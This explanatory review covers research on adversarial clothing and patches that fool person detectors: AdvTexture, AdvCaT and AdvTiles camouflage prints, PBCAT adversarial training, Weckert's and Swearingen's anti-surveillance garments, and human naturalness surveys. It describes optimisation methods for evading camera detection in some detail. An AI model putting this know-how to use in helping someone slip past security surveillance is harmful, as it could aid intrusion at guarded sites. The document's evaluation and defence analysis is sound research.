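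The cartoon patterns did poorly in later comparisons. Yan and colleagues list one computed against YOLOv2 that left that detector's average precision at 64%, only slightly better than plain grey in the 2021 tests. Xie and colleagues put several patterns on simulated vehicles and asked 20 volunteers to rate their naturalness. The cartoon pattern scored 5.375, nearly the same as the 2021 generated pattern at 5.365, while a pattern designed only to match the background scored 6.349. The test used vehicles rather than clothing, but it gives no sign that the weaker cartoon pattern looks more natural than the generated one.

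In *DiffPatch*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a diffusion model to alter a reference image supplied by the user, instead of starting from noise. They report attacks about as strong as those of unnatural patches. Repeating the optimisation makes the patch stronger but less like the reference image, so the trade-off returns when the attacker needs one particular picture. The paper appeared the following year as *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025).

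### Which teams asked people

*Diffusion to Confusion*, *Patch of Invisibility*, *Diff-NAT* and the paper on the 2021 patches all surveyed people's reactions. Three of these surveys included both the 2019 and 2021 methods, and the table shows their naturalness scores.

| Survey | People | 2019 method | 2021 method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 24 in each of two groups | 8.3% | 62.5% to 75.0% | none |
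| Lin and colleagues | 114 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 69.3% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | 14.6% | 59.6% | 72.3% |

The 2019 method scored lower than every generator-based method in the table in all three surveys, which is the most dependable result in this line of work. Scores for the 2021 method varied much more. Up to three quarters of voters called its patches natural in its designers' survey, but only 16 of 114 people called the patch that Lin and colleagues showed them natural.

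Much of this probably depends on which patch people saw. Lapid and colleagues used three patches from each method, and those from the 2021 method scored 25%, 54% and 100%. Participants rated pictures from 1 to 7, and the team rescaled the averages to 0 to 100. The 100% therefore probably means this patch had the highest average of the nine, not that all 40 people gave it a 7. If so, the older method produced the best-rated picture in the survey, although the newer method had the better average.

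Lin and colleagues asked people to label each picture natural or unnatural. They report that 0.01% called the cartoon patch by Tan and colleagues natural, compared with 99.99% for a real photograph. Neither figure is possible with 114 voters, since one vote is nearly 0.9%, so they presumably mean 0% and 100%. The survey may also underrate cartoons, because people can call a cartoon unnatural as a picture and still find it unremarkable on a T-shirt.

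For *Diff-NAT*, 45 people each picked the four most natural patches out of 16. All six of the new patches finished in the top nine, and one of them got 34 votes, or 76%. The other eight in the top nine, including the remaining five new patches, got between 27% and 38%, only modestly above the 25% average expected from random picking. The result for the new patches as a group is therefore weaker than the 76% suggests.

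Guesmi and colleagues describe their patch as less conspicuous and harder for human observers to identify, but they ran no survey. The *DiffPatch* team didn't ask people either, and instead measured naturalness with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that software can compare their content. A high score shows that the patch still resembles the reference image by CLIP's measure, but not whether a person would find it odd. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) is more cautious about its patch, which is meant to blend with clothing. It lists naturalness among its limitations and suggests disguising future patches as common patterns.

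All the generator-based methods assume that pictures close to a generator's usual output will look natural to people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures that differed in how natural they looked. For each pair, it compared people's judgements with the difference in a generator's loss, which is roughly how badly the model fits a picture. In the best results across the models and settings tested, the correlation was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for physical scenes, where some of the pictures had inconsistent lighting. Squaring these values shows that the loss can account for about 71% of the variation in people's judgements for faces and 41% for scenes. A bound like τ is therefore at most a rough guide to what people will find natural, and a rougher one for scenes than for faces.

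## Whole garments made to pass as camouflage clothing

A dog image on the chest hides its wearer only from a camera in front, and repeating the image all over the shirt makes the clothing look odd again. Zhanhao Hu and other researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a different group from the one that made the 2021 dog patches, first developed AdvTexture, a 2022 fabric that works from most angles but looks garish. They then worked on appearance with AdvCaT, a 2023 fabric that imitates camouflage print.

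### Why a front patch fails from the side

The optimiser computes a patch as one complete image. When the wearer turns, the camera sees only a strip of it, stretched and folded, which may have little effect on the detector. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Repeating the patch across the cloth fills the camera's view again, but with pieces of several copies, in an arrangement the optimiser never tested.

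In a digital test, the 2019 patch was much less effective when repeated and cropped at random. The original patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 35%. Repeating it and pasting a random square of the result onto each person left average precision at 83%, compared with 96% for random colours.

AdvTexture is designed so that every piece of the cloth works by itself. The researchers trained an image generator that applies the same rule at every point, so pieces cut from different places resemble each other. They then searched for a single unit to repeat, treating its opposite edges as joined so that the search also covered pieces straddling two copies. A random square of this fabric cut the detector's average precision to 36%, nearly as low as the intact 2019 patch did.

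A tailor made the fabric into T-shirts, skirts and dresses, and three people wearing them turned slowly in a circle two metres from a camera. YOLOv2's average precision was 36% for AdvTexture, but at least 95% for the 2019 patch and the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues, whether or not the team had repeated those two designs over the cloth. AdvTexture's success rate, averaged over nine confidence thresholds, was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, so having more fabric in view helped. The rate was close to 100% from the front and back, and lower from the side, where less cloth is visible.

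The fabric is also "very conspicuous to humans", as Hu and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper. They said that a natural look is hard to achieve with a repeating pattern. Many ordinary fabrics have repeating patterns too, but these are checks, stripes or flowers, which people expect to see on clothes.

### Borrowing the look of camouflage

Camouflage print suits this kind of attack because it consists of irregular blotches that nobody expects to form a picture, so an optimiser can rearrange them. Hu and colleagues imitated digital camouflage, in which small rectangles of a few colours cluster into larger patches.

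Their search starts with a short, fixed list of colours and a set of points scattered over the cloth, each assigned one colour. A spot on the cloth tends to take the colour of the nearest points, which produces irregular patches. As the optimiser moves the points, the patches grow, shrink and change shape. It can also adjust some of the random variation that affects a spot's colour, but it can't introduce a new colour.

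A strict nearest-point rule would make this search very difficult, because moving a point slightly leaves most spots unchanged and gives the optimiser no indication of whether the move helped. During the search, each spot therefore has a probability for every colour, and the probabilities change smoothly as the points move. The finished cloth has one colour at each spot.

To cover all viewing angles, the team rendered the pattern on a computer figure in a T-shirt and trousers, and simulated the cloth stretching. Seams complicate this because two points that touch on the finished shirt can be far apart on the flat pieces it is sewn from, so stretching those pieces can move colours from the back of the shirt onto the front. To avoid this, the team did the stretching on a second map, where points that are neighbours on the body remain neighbours.

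Clothes computed with the simulated stretching fooled Faster R-CNN in 86% of real frames, compared with 19% for clothes computed without it. Wu and colleagues had found that random crumpling weakened their patterns, but this stretching was also random. Random distortion can evidently help, at least when it is consistent with how the garment fits together.

### Ratings beside success rates

Hu and colleagues showed 93 people, aged 18 to 57, eight pictures of the same T-shirt in different prints. Each person scored every picture from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). For a fair comparison, the team repeated the earlier patches over the whole garment. The table lists the average scores alongside success rates from a separate digital test against Faster R-CNN.

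| Print | Naturalness, 1 to 7 | Success rate, overlap threshold 0.1 | Success rate, overlap threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common texture | 6.08 | not listed | not listed |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | not listed | not listed |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 | 99.21% | 99.52% |
| 2021 generated patch, repeated | 2.54 | 43.66% | 67.40% |
| 2019 patch, repeated | 2.05 | 72.27% | 85.97% |
| AdvTexture | 1.69 | 21.73% | 99.98% |

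AdvCaT scored more than two points above every other computed pattern, a gap far too large to be chance. It scored only 0.16 below ordinary camouflage, a gap that could easily be chance. But ordinary camouflage scored a full point below the common texture, so even a perfect imitation of camouflage would look less natural than many other shirts.

The survey also covered only T-shirts, whereas the detector tests used a T-shirt with matching trousers. A person in camouflage from neck to ankle may well look odder than the picture people rated. The low score for the 2021 patch also calls for caution, because its designers meant it to appear once, on the chest.

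The two columns of success rates differ in how closely a box must fit the wearer to count as a detection. Suppose the correct box around a person is 200 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the same width around only the top 50 pixels. The overlap is 50/200, or 0.25, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5 and a detection at 0.1. An alarm that responds to any person box would sound for this one, so the lower threshold is a better guide for a guarded site.

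The choice of threshold matters most for AdvTexture, whose success rate fell from 99.98% at a threshold of 0.5 to 21.73% at 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. So in nearly every picture, the detector drew a person box that at least partly overlapped the wearer's. AdvCaT still succeeded in 95% of pictures at 0.01, though Hu and colleagues consider that threshold too low to be reliable. The 2022 clothing tests used a threshold of 0.5, so they probably overstate how often AdvTexture would avoid an alarm.

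### What this does to the trade-off

At the 0.1 threshold, the most natural computed pattern was also the strongest, although the paper on the 2021 patches called a trade-off between naturalness and strength inevitable. The rest of the table shows no clear trend. The generated patch looked better than the 2019 patch but worked less well. AdvTexture looked worst, and it was the weakest at one threshold and the strongest at the other.

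The same trade-off appears within AdvCaT. One setting controls how freely the optimiser can adjust the pattern. In the supplement, Hu and colleagues report that loosening it made the attack more successful but the print less like camouflage, and at the loosest setting the print "looked somehow strange". They chose a compromise by eye, without asking raters.

These findings are compatible because the designs differ in much more than appearance. The team optimised AdvCaT on the same kind of rendered figure they used to test it, while the older patches were made using flat pictures pasted onto photographs. Simulated stretching alone raised AdvCaT's real-world success by 67 points under the same camouflage restriction. Better simulation of bodies and cloth can easily outweigh the effectiveness an attacker loses by making the pattern look ordinary.

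A cleaner test would compare the same method with and without the camouflage restriction. Zhang and colleagues came close in 2025, when they reused the AdvCaT simulation but allowed any colours, because naturalness didn't matter for their purpose. Their pattern reduced an undefended Faster R-CNN's average precision to 0.03%. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, measured 0.3% for AdvCaT. Both figures are so close to zero that the restriction seems to weaken the attack very little.

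The gap was much wider on a Faster R-CNN trained to withstand faint noise. When the attacker had full access to this detector, the unrestricted pattern cut average precision to 6%, and AdvCaT cut it to 40%. The numbers come from separate papers whose set-ups may differ, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that looking natural makes a pattern only slightly less effective against an ordinary detector, which is very easy to fool, but much less effective against a more robust one.

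### Outside the designers' simulation

AdvCaT's 99% comes from rendered pictures. In the physical test, three actors turned in a circle three metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 85.94% of 192 frames. The detector found people in random camouflage every time, so the computed arrangement caused the misses. The attack's success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under four metres.

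The pattern also transferred unevenly between detectors. In digital tests, AdvCaT clothing computed against Faster R-CNN succeeded 92% of the time against Mask R-CNN, a close relative, and 65% against Deformable DETR, which has a different design. The paper gives a rate of 23.26% against YOLOv3, but its supplement lists 28.21% for that pair and 23.26% for a pattern computed against Deformable DETR, so the figure in the main text probably comes from the wrong row. At either rate, an attacker who guessed the wrong detector could fail most of the time.

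None of these tests measured whether an outfit hides someone continuously. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* that existing methods usually compute patterns frame by frame and fail to keep the wearer hidden through long videos as the body moves and the cloth changes shape. They propose optimising shirts, trousers and hats over whole sequences instead.

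### Camouflage from tiles

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published *AdvTiles*, which builds camouflage from small square tiles. They argue that AdvCaT's points shape large areas, so the optimiser can't refine one small area independently. Their optimiser adjusts the blotches on each tile and chooses where each tile goes. Penalties favour neighbouring tiles with matching edges, so that the blotches continue across the joins.

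The team used YOLOv5 to compare the designs on a rendered figure. They tested the patches and AdvTexture both as a single patch and repeated over all the clothing.

| Design | Success rate as a patch | Success rate over all the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| 2021 generated patch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvReal, a 2026 patch | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| Random camouflage | not applicable | 12.8% |
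| AdvCaT | not applicable | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | not applicable | 97.5% |

AdvTiles beat AdvCaT by 24 points. It beat AdvTexture and AdvReal, when these covered the clothing, by less than one point, which is within the variation the team reported. AdvTiles therefore performs about as well as the strongest conspicuous designs.

In the table, AdvTexture is also 23 points ahead of AdvCaT, which reverses part of the 2023 result. The detector and the rendering have changed, and the overlap rule may have too. Each team also found its own design strongest. The claim that the most natural pattern is the strongest therefore depends heavily on who ran the test and how.

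Despite its 97.5% success rate, AdvTiles may cause an alarm in more than 2.5% of pictures, because incorrect person boxes can also trigger one. Wang and colleagues report a precision of about 25% for AdvTiles, meaning that about a quarter of the detector's person boxes were correct. If each picture contains one person, 100 pictures would produce two or three correct boxes and about eight incorrect ones. Random camouflage would produce about two incorrect boxes, so most of the eight seem to come from the AdvTiles pattern.

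An incorrect box might surround part of the wearer or something else in the scene, and many alarm systems would go off either way. As many as 10% of pictures could then cause an alarm. This estimate is rough because the precision varied a lot between runs. The same calculation for AdvReal repeated over the clothing gives about 30 incorrect boxes per 100 pictures, although its success rate is almost the same.

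AdvTiles also weakened with distance. Its digital success rate fell from 96% at three metres to 61% at nine. Camera height made less difference, which matters because surveillance cameras often look down on people. At a camera angle of 30 degrees, AdvTiles succeeded 89% of the time, while AdvCaT succeeded 15% of the time, about the same as random camouflage. The team also made real clothing and reported success rates above 90% at most horizontal angles.

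The main text of the AdvTiles paper reports no ratings by people, so the AdvCaT survey is the nearest evidence of how natural AdvTiles looks. The survey suggests that people can find a computed camouflage print fairly natural, but it tested a different pattern, so AdvTiles could score higher or lower.

Even an outfit with a convincing camouflage print could be the most noticeable one at an industrial site where everyone else wears plain work clothes. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer makes its pattern appear.

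### Training detectors to resist the clothes

A site can also look for a detector that is harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers disturb each training picture in a way that confuses the current model, then train the model to give the right answer anyway. If x is a picture, y the correct answer, δ the disturbance and θ the model's weights, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

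Here f is the detector and L measures its error. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Developers have to limit the size of the disturbance δ, since an unlimited one could erase the person.

Li and colleagues added two disturbances to the training pictures. They placed a patch at a random position on about half of the objects, keeping only the parts of the patch to which the detector was most sensitive. They also covered the whole picture with noise too faint for people to see. The table shows the average precision of Faster R-CNN with and without this training. The team computed each attack pattern with full access to the detector under attack.

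| Training | Ordinary photographs | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches and faint noise (PBCAT) | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The detector improved against AdvTexture and AdvCaT even though its training pictures contained no adversarial clothing. Patches alone didn't produce this improvement, since a detector trained only with them had an average precision of 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT. Larger patches didn't solve the problem either, perhaps because they covered too much of the object for the model to learn from it.

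An attacker without access to the trained detector does worse. Li and colleagues computed a 2021-style generated patch against a standard Faster R-CNN. On that patch, the standard detector's average precision was 54%, and the PBCAT version's was 86%.

Which pattern worked better depended on the detector. FCOS, another widely used detector, was fooled more by the natural-looking AdvCaT, scoring 26% against it and 55% against the loud AdvTexture. DN-DETR, a newer design, was fooled more by AdvTexture, scoring 17% against it and 57% against AdvCaT.

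Li and colleagues left the YOLO detectors, which many of the attack papers target, out of *PBCAT*. According to the appendix, their method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO. They expect the method to work on YOLO too, but they haven't shown it.

The physical evidence is limited. Li and colleagues ran their Faster R-CNN on four videos supplied by the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and it detected the wearers in most frames, though they don't give a count. The designers made those clothes before PBCAT existed, so the videos can't show how well it would work against clothes designed to defeat it.

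That difference had a large effect on the detector trained only with faint noise. In physical tests by Zhang and colleagues, it missed the wearer in 5% of images when the clothes were made to fool an undefended detector, but in 77% when they were made to fool the trained one. PBCAT wasn't among the nine defences in that study, but it did better in digital tests, so it might also do better against real clothes.

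A defence that does well in digital tests can still fail against real clothes. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting usually weaken an attack. This is often true, but Zhang and colleagues found an exception when they tested Jedi, a defence that finds suspicious areas of a picture and paints over them. Against the outfit made to beat several defences at once, Jedi had the best average precision of the nine in simulation. In the physical test it came fifth and missed the wearer in 87.5% of images. A site considering a hardened detector should therefore ask for results on real clothes whose patterns were computed against that detector.

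## Loud shirts worn to be seen: Digital Camouflage and similar projects in 2026

AdvCaT and AdvTiles clothes were meant to pass as ordinary camouflage, but some designers are happy for people to stare. In August 2026, the German artist Simon Weckert presented a garish shirt as a protest against police cameras in Berlin. The same month, the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented patterns meant to confuse surveillance software, with little concern for how they look. The artist Adam Harvey had tried something similar with make-up in 2010.

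### A shirt for Kottbusser Tor

Weckert's earlier work also relied on a machine's mistake. In 2020 he pulled a handcart of 99 phones slowly along a street, which made Google Maps show a traffic jam that didn't exist, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*.

The new shirt is a short-sleeved button-up covered in blurry green and pink blobs. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern with open-source software from Hu and colleagues' AdvTexture project and tested it against YOLO detectors. The AdvTexture fabric got the lowest naturalness score in the 2023 survey.

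Weckert told Dezeen, for *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, that the pattern works because its colours and overlapping shapes stop the detector from joining the parts of a body into one figure. This explanation is plausible, but he found the pattern by trial and error against the detector, which doesn't show why it works.

A reporter for 404 Media tried the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a green box marked "PERSON" that vanished when the reporter held up the shirt, returned when the reporter took it away, and vanished again on a second try. This was a more complete miss than many of those counted for AdvTexture, because the whole box disappeared.

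The test was easy, though, because Koebler held the shirt instead of wearing it, so the pattern didn't have to work while wrapped around a walking body. Even a plain grey patch on the chest makes people harder to detect, so repeating the test with an ordinary shirt would show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reports the same result from a similar detector that runs in a web browser. The test apparently used one of Weckert's own pictures, and the detector boxed the people in the background but not the man in the shirt. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to Weckert's set-up, but a picture the designer chose can't show how often the shirt fails.

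Weckert writes that the shirt's results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no pattern can defeat every system. Dezeen's article opens with a much stronger claim, describing a shirt that AI video systems can't detect.

### What nobody outside can test

Weckert also filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, the Berlin square where the police cameras are. The software in his video drew boxes around every passer-by except the wearer. But the software was a generic copy of YOLO, not the police system, and Reuter notes that nobody knows whether the clothes would work against the police system.

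The police pilot began in August 2026. According to MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026), which cites the German broadcaster Tagesschau, the software looks for dangerous situations and behaviour and doesn't identify faces. Weckert says the authorities are keeping the software's manufacturer secret.

How the software works matters as much as who made it. If it first finds each person and then classifies what that person is doing, it would not classify anyone it failed to find. If it looks for violent movement in the picture as a whole, a shirt that defeats a person detector might make no difference. Any officers watching the pictures live will see the wearer either way.

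Weckert makes this secrecy part of his argument. If a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used detector, he asks, how far should people trust a system that outsiders can't test? Patterns that fool one detector often don't work on others, so his demonstration doesn't show that the Berlin system would fail. It still supports his argument because it gives the public a good reason to ask for test results.

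Weckert writes that the shirt is "not a tool for evading the police", and it doesn't promise anonymity. Worn in public, it is "a visible signal" that not everyone consents to being read by machines. Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes a shorter version, "an art project – not a security product". Weckert sells the shirt, so the disclaimer also protects him from disappointed customers. But the design fits his account, because someone trying to avoid police officers' notice would be unlikely to choose such a conspicuous shirt.

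### Thirty-one million tests

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, is closer to engineering than to art. He presented it at two Las Vegas security conferences, Black Hat and Def Con, on 6 and 7 August 2026. *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, a preview by Price, a member of the Black Hat review board, describes a genetic algorithm that generates patterns for printing on fabric. Such an algorithm scores a batch of patterns, combines and randomly alters the best to make the next batch, and repeats.

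According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests, and the project covers 11 computer vision models. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, writes of 31 million patterns, but one pattern can be tested on several models. If every pattern were tested on all 11, 31.7 million tests would cover fewer than three million patterns.

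Either number describes the size of the search, not how well the clothes work. A very large search can mislead. Suppose a program tests a million patterns on ten photographs each, and every pattern fools the detector in half of all photographs. Each pattern has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so nearly a thousand would score ten out of ten by luck. The winners need another test on new photographs, and then one on printed cloth. Paganini mentions "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use", and the teams behind the T-shirt and the sweatshirts found such gaps too.

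Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East, "I have beat every model I have tested," but he is still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once. People walking through a city pass cameras that run different software, so a separate pattern for each model would be of little use to them. Xu and colleagues had trouble making one pattern work against only two detectors. The article opens by saying that the brand promises patterns good enough to scramble 11 models, which goes further than Swearingen's own account.

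Price writes that Swearingen tests the same model architectures that run inside police body cameras and commercial face-search systems. But an architecture is only the layout of a network. Two companies can train the same layout on different pictures and get detectors that make different mistakes, so fooling a public model doesn't show that a pattern would fool the commercial product.

Price also lists three steps that the patterns are meant to disrupt: finding a person, finding a face and matching the face to a name. If a shirt defeats the person detector, a system that looks for faces only where it has detected a person would miss the wearer's face too, but one that searches the whole picture could still identify them. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) evaluated disguises in real life and concluded that digital attacks, though they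 work well, don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

The first public test of noRecognition used a car. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which is known for its number-plate readers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards. Even if it was, a result from a rigid car is weak evidence that the pattern would work on a shirt worn by someone walking. TechSpot also points out that the pattern doesn't stop the camera from recording.

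Reports disagree on how the clothes look to people. Price writes that nothing about the fabric would seem unusual to a person standing next to the wearer, but cites no test. Fast Company Middle East describes patterns designed for function before appearance, most of them repeating tiles. Repeated patterns scored badly for naturalness in the 2023 survey. Swearingen's patterns could score better, but finding out would require surveying people with no stake in the project.

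### What the sellers have shown

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their software on them. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the patterns. Weckert makes a similar complaint about the Berlin police. Each noRecognition garment also has its own pattern, so a successful test of one wouldn't show that another works. According to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, the crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, which shows that people want such clothes but not whether they work.

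Other sellers make broader claims. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the Italian label Cap_able said its clothes made wearers invisible to facial recognition, while NtechLab, which sells facial recognition, said its own product worked anyway. Each company had a commercial interest in its claim.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the adversarial clothing trade is "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and says even a tested garment could stop working when the software changes. Reuter reports a similar criticism and gives the example of the pandemic, when face recognition at first struggled with masks and then improved.

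Schneier's objection is strong against buying these clothes for protection but much weaker against wearing them as a protest, because a protest shirt can show resistance even if every camera detects its wearer. Schneier quotes another critic, Bell, who says that none of the products are "tried and tested" but still values them as "a visible sign of resistance".

### Make-up that people were meant to see

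Harvey's project started with the same idea. *CV Dazzle* describes a 2010 master's thesis that used bold make-up and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones face detector, which was then widely used. The detector examined a picture in 20 to 25 stages, looking for expected areas of light and dark, such as the shadows around the eyes. The make-up and hair disrupted those areas, so the face no longer scored highly enough to be detected.

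Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, but only in still photographs posed and lit much like passport pictures. Security companies had moved to other methods by about 2016, and Harvey has advised against using those five looks since then. Two newer looks, from 2020, target neural networks.

The make-up attracted plenty of human attention. A reporter who wore make-up of this kind in Midtown Manhattan described office workers turning to look and laugh, and a mother and daughter hurrying away (Vice, 2020). The reporter concluded that what makes a person invisible to surveillance makes them "hyper-visible" in real life. The artist Jillian Mayer told the reporter that the idea was "being so boldly there that you can't be seen."

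Harvey answers several criticisms of CV Dazzle but not this one directly. The closest thing to a reply is the project's stated aim to let people remain visible to one another while becoming less visible to software. In an early summary, Harvey calls the make-up "camouflage to computers and decoration to humans", so stares don't mean that the design has failed.

Harvey also explains that software is the greater worry because computer vision can work remotely, across a network and on a huge scale, unlike a person looking at a face in the street. Weckert made a similar distinction, telling Koebler that somebody watching through a camera was "one thing" but that AI now does the analysis. This is a reasonable answer for someone who objects to mass monitoring, but it is less help to someone who fears one particular observer, such as a police officer at a demonstration.

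### Attention as a purpose and as a cost

Weckert's shirt is a protest, so stares and questions from strangers help it, and he had no reason to make the pattern quieter. Its loudness therefore doesn't show that a pattern must be loud to work. AdvTiles, for example, imitates camouflage and still did well in its team's tests. Stares could stop an intruder from entering a guarded site, so an intruder who wanted to fool both software and people might choose a very different garment.

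The shirt's fame doesn't show that a guard would catch someone wearing it either. The people who stared at the Vice reporter were close by on a busy street, and they were looking at a painted face. A camera operator might see the shirt as a few coloured dots on one screen among many. Gizmodo's writer calls it "incredibly conspicuous to the human eye", but was looking at a photograph of it while writing about it.

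Some protesters may want a crowd to notice them during a march without wanting anyone to identify them a month later. The camera keeps recording, so a distinctive shirt could help an investigator later, and newer software might detect a wearer whom the original system missed.

Publicity also helps Weckert by spreading his message, but it could hurt an intruder, because each news report about the shirt teaches people what an adversarial pattern looks like. A guard who has seen the reports might recognise the print as an attempt to fool the cameras, which is a much stronger reason to stop someone than a loud shirt alone.

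## How people have been asked to judge these patterns

A few research teams have tried to measure how often people notice an adversarial pattern and what they think of it, which anecdotes about stares in the street can't show. They have mostly shown people pictures and asked how natural the pictures looked.

The most thorough of these projects is Li and colleagues' 2023 Physical Attack Naturalness study, which used simulated cars because the team was interested in self-driving. It tested several attacks under the same conditions, which studies of clothing have rarely done.

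### What the claims rested on

The 20 papers that claimed a natural or stealthy look came from a survey of 48 papers on physical attacks. The team counted 11 that had no experiment to support the claim, but that count may be too low. A table of the same papers in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, lists no evaluation for 13 of those that made the claim.

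Only five of the 20 papers included a human study, and their questions differed. One team asked people to name the object under attack, which tests only whether it is recognizable, so a car covered in orange blobs would easily pass. Other teams asked for a yes or no on whether a picture looked natural, a score out of ten, or a ranking. These answers can't be put on one scale, so Li and colleagues ran the same test on five published attacks.

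### Rating cars in a simulator

They used a driving simulator to make pictures of a car in seven versions. Five carried an attack, one had a harmless painting, and one was unaltered. Each version appeared at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, at three distances and from 32 directions, for a total of 2,688 pictures (7 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 32).

The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each saw 320 pictures. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the person looked. The screen then went dark, and the person rated the picture by pressing a key from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

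| Car | Pictures used in the design | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 3.93 |
| Harmless painting | ten, including a cat, a dog and a flower | 2.85 |
| MeshAdv attack | none | 2.77 |
| UPC attack | the same ten | 2.48 |
| AdvCam attack | five of the ten | 2.44 |
| DAS attack | five of the ten | 2.30 |
| CAMOU attack | none | 2.13 |

AdvCam and DAS had been presented as more natural-looking than other attacks, yet both scored below MeshAdv, which doesn't imitate a picture. Even MeshAdv scored more than a point below the unaltered car.

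The harmless painting scored almost as low as MeshAdv, so that gap is weak evidence that people will spot an attack. The painting and the UPC attack used the same ten pictures, so comparing them shows roughly what bothered people. Painting the car lowered its score by 1.08 points, and turning the painting into an attack lowered it by a further 0.37, so most of the drop came from decorating the car at all. If a guard reacted the same way, they would be about as wary of a novelty T-shirt as of an adversarial one.

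### Distance, light, angle and gaze

Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to 34.73%, far more than the choice of picture did. When Li and colleagues switched to a picture of a cat, ratings rose by 8.09% for UPC, 6.01% for AdvCam and 5.04% for DAS. UPC's gain, the largest of the three, is about 0.2 points, which would still leave UPC below the harmless painting.

Cars looked more natural from farther away, presumably because the details of a pattern are harder to see at a distance. However, the distances were only 5, 8 and 10 metres, and many surveillance cameras are much farther from the people they film.

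Participants also rated cars as more natural in brighter light. According to the supplement, the team told them to judge whether each picture was "natural and beautiful", so night scenes may have scored lower because they looked gloomy. The ratings therefore don't mean that people would notice a pattern more easily at night.

The effect of camera angle is harder to use because the paper and its supplement list different angles. The paper lists eight pitch angles (how steeply the camera looks down) and four yaw angles (its position around the car), while the supplement lists four pitch angles and eight yaw angles. The paper also reports that cars looked most natural at a pitch of 0 degrees, which isn't among the pitches in the supplement. Angle clearly affected how natural the cars looked, but it is uncertain whether they looked most natural from ground level or from above, which matters for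 sites with cameras on poles.

Conditions also changed which attack looked better. UPC beat AdvCam overall, but AdvCam beat UPC at 10 metres and from some directions. A designer could therefore win a comparison by choosing a favourable view, perhaps unintentionally. To prevent this, Li and colleagues recommend that future tests use a fixed set of ten views. All ten show the car in daylight from 5 metres, so the test would miss the reversal at 10 metres.

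The eye-tracking results come closest to measuring conspicuousness. People gave lower ratings when their gaze was concentrated in a small area and when it stayed on the car. It isn't clear which caused which. An odd pattern may hold the eye, but people who look at a car for longer may also find more wrong with it. DAS was designed to escape human attention, and eye tracking showed nothing distinctive about how people looked at it.

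These participants were given one car to look at and told to judge it, so their eye movements can't show whether a camera operator watching a dozen feeds would have looked at that picture at all.

### How far to trust a rating

Participants disagreed a great deal. Li and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is close to 0 when a person's score has little to do with which picture they saw, and 1 when everyone gives the same picture the same score. It was 0.22, and rose to 0.34 after the team removed the ratings that fitted worst with the rest, but doing so was almost certain to raise it.

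Interviews with the participants suggest one reason their scores differed. Two said they had been unsure when two neighbouring scores both seemed right, and three said they had developed their own vague criteria for each score. The team averaged the scores of at least ten people for every picture, which smooths out much of this disagreement, but a single guard who meets an intruder may judge the clothing differently from the average.

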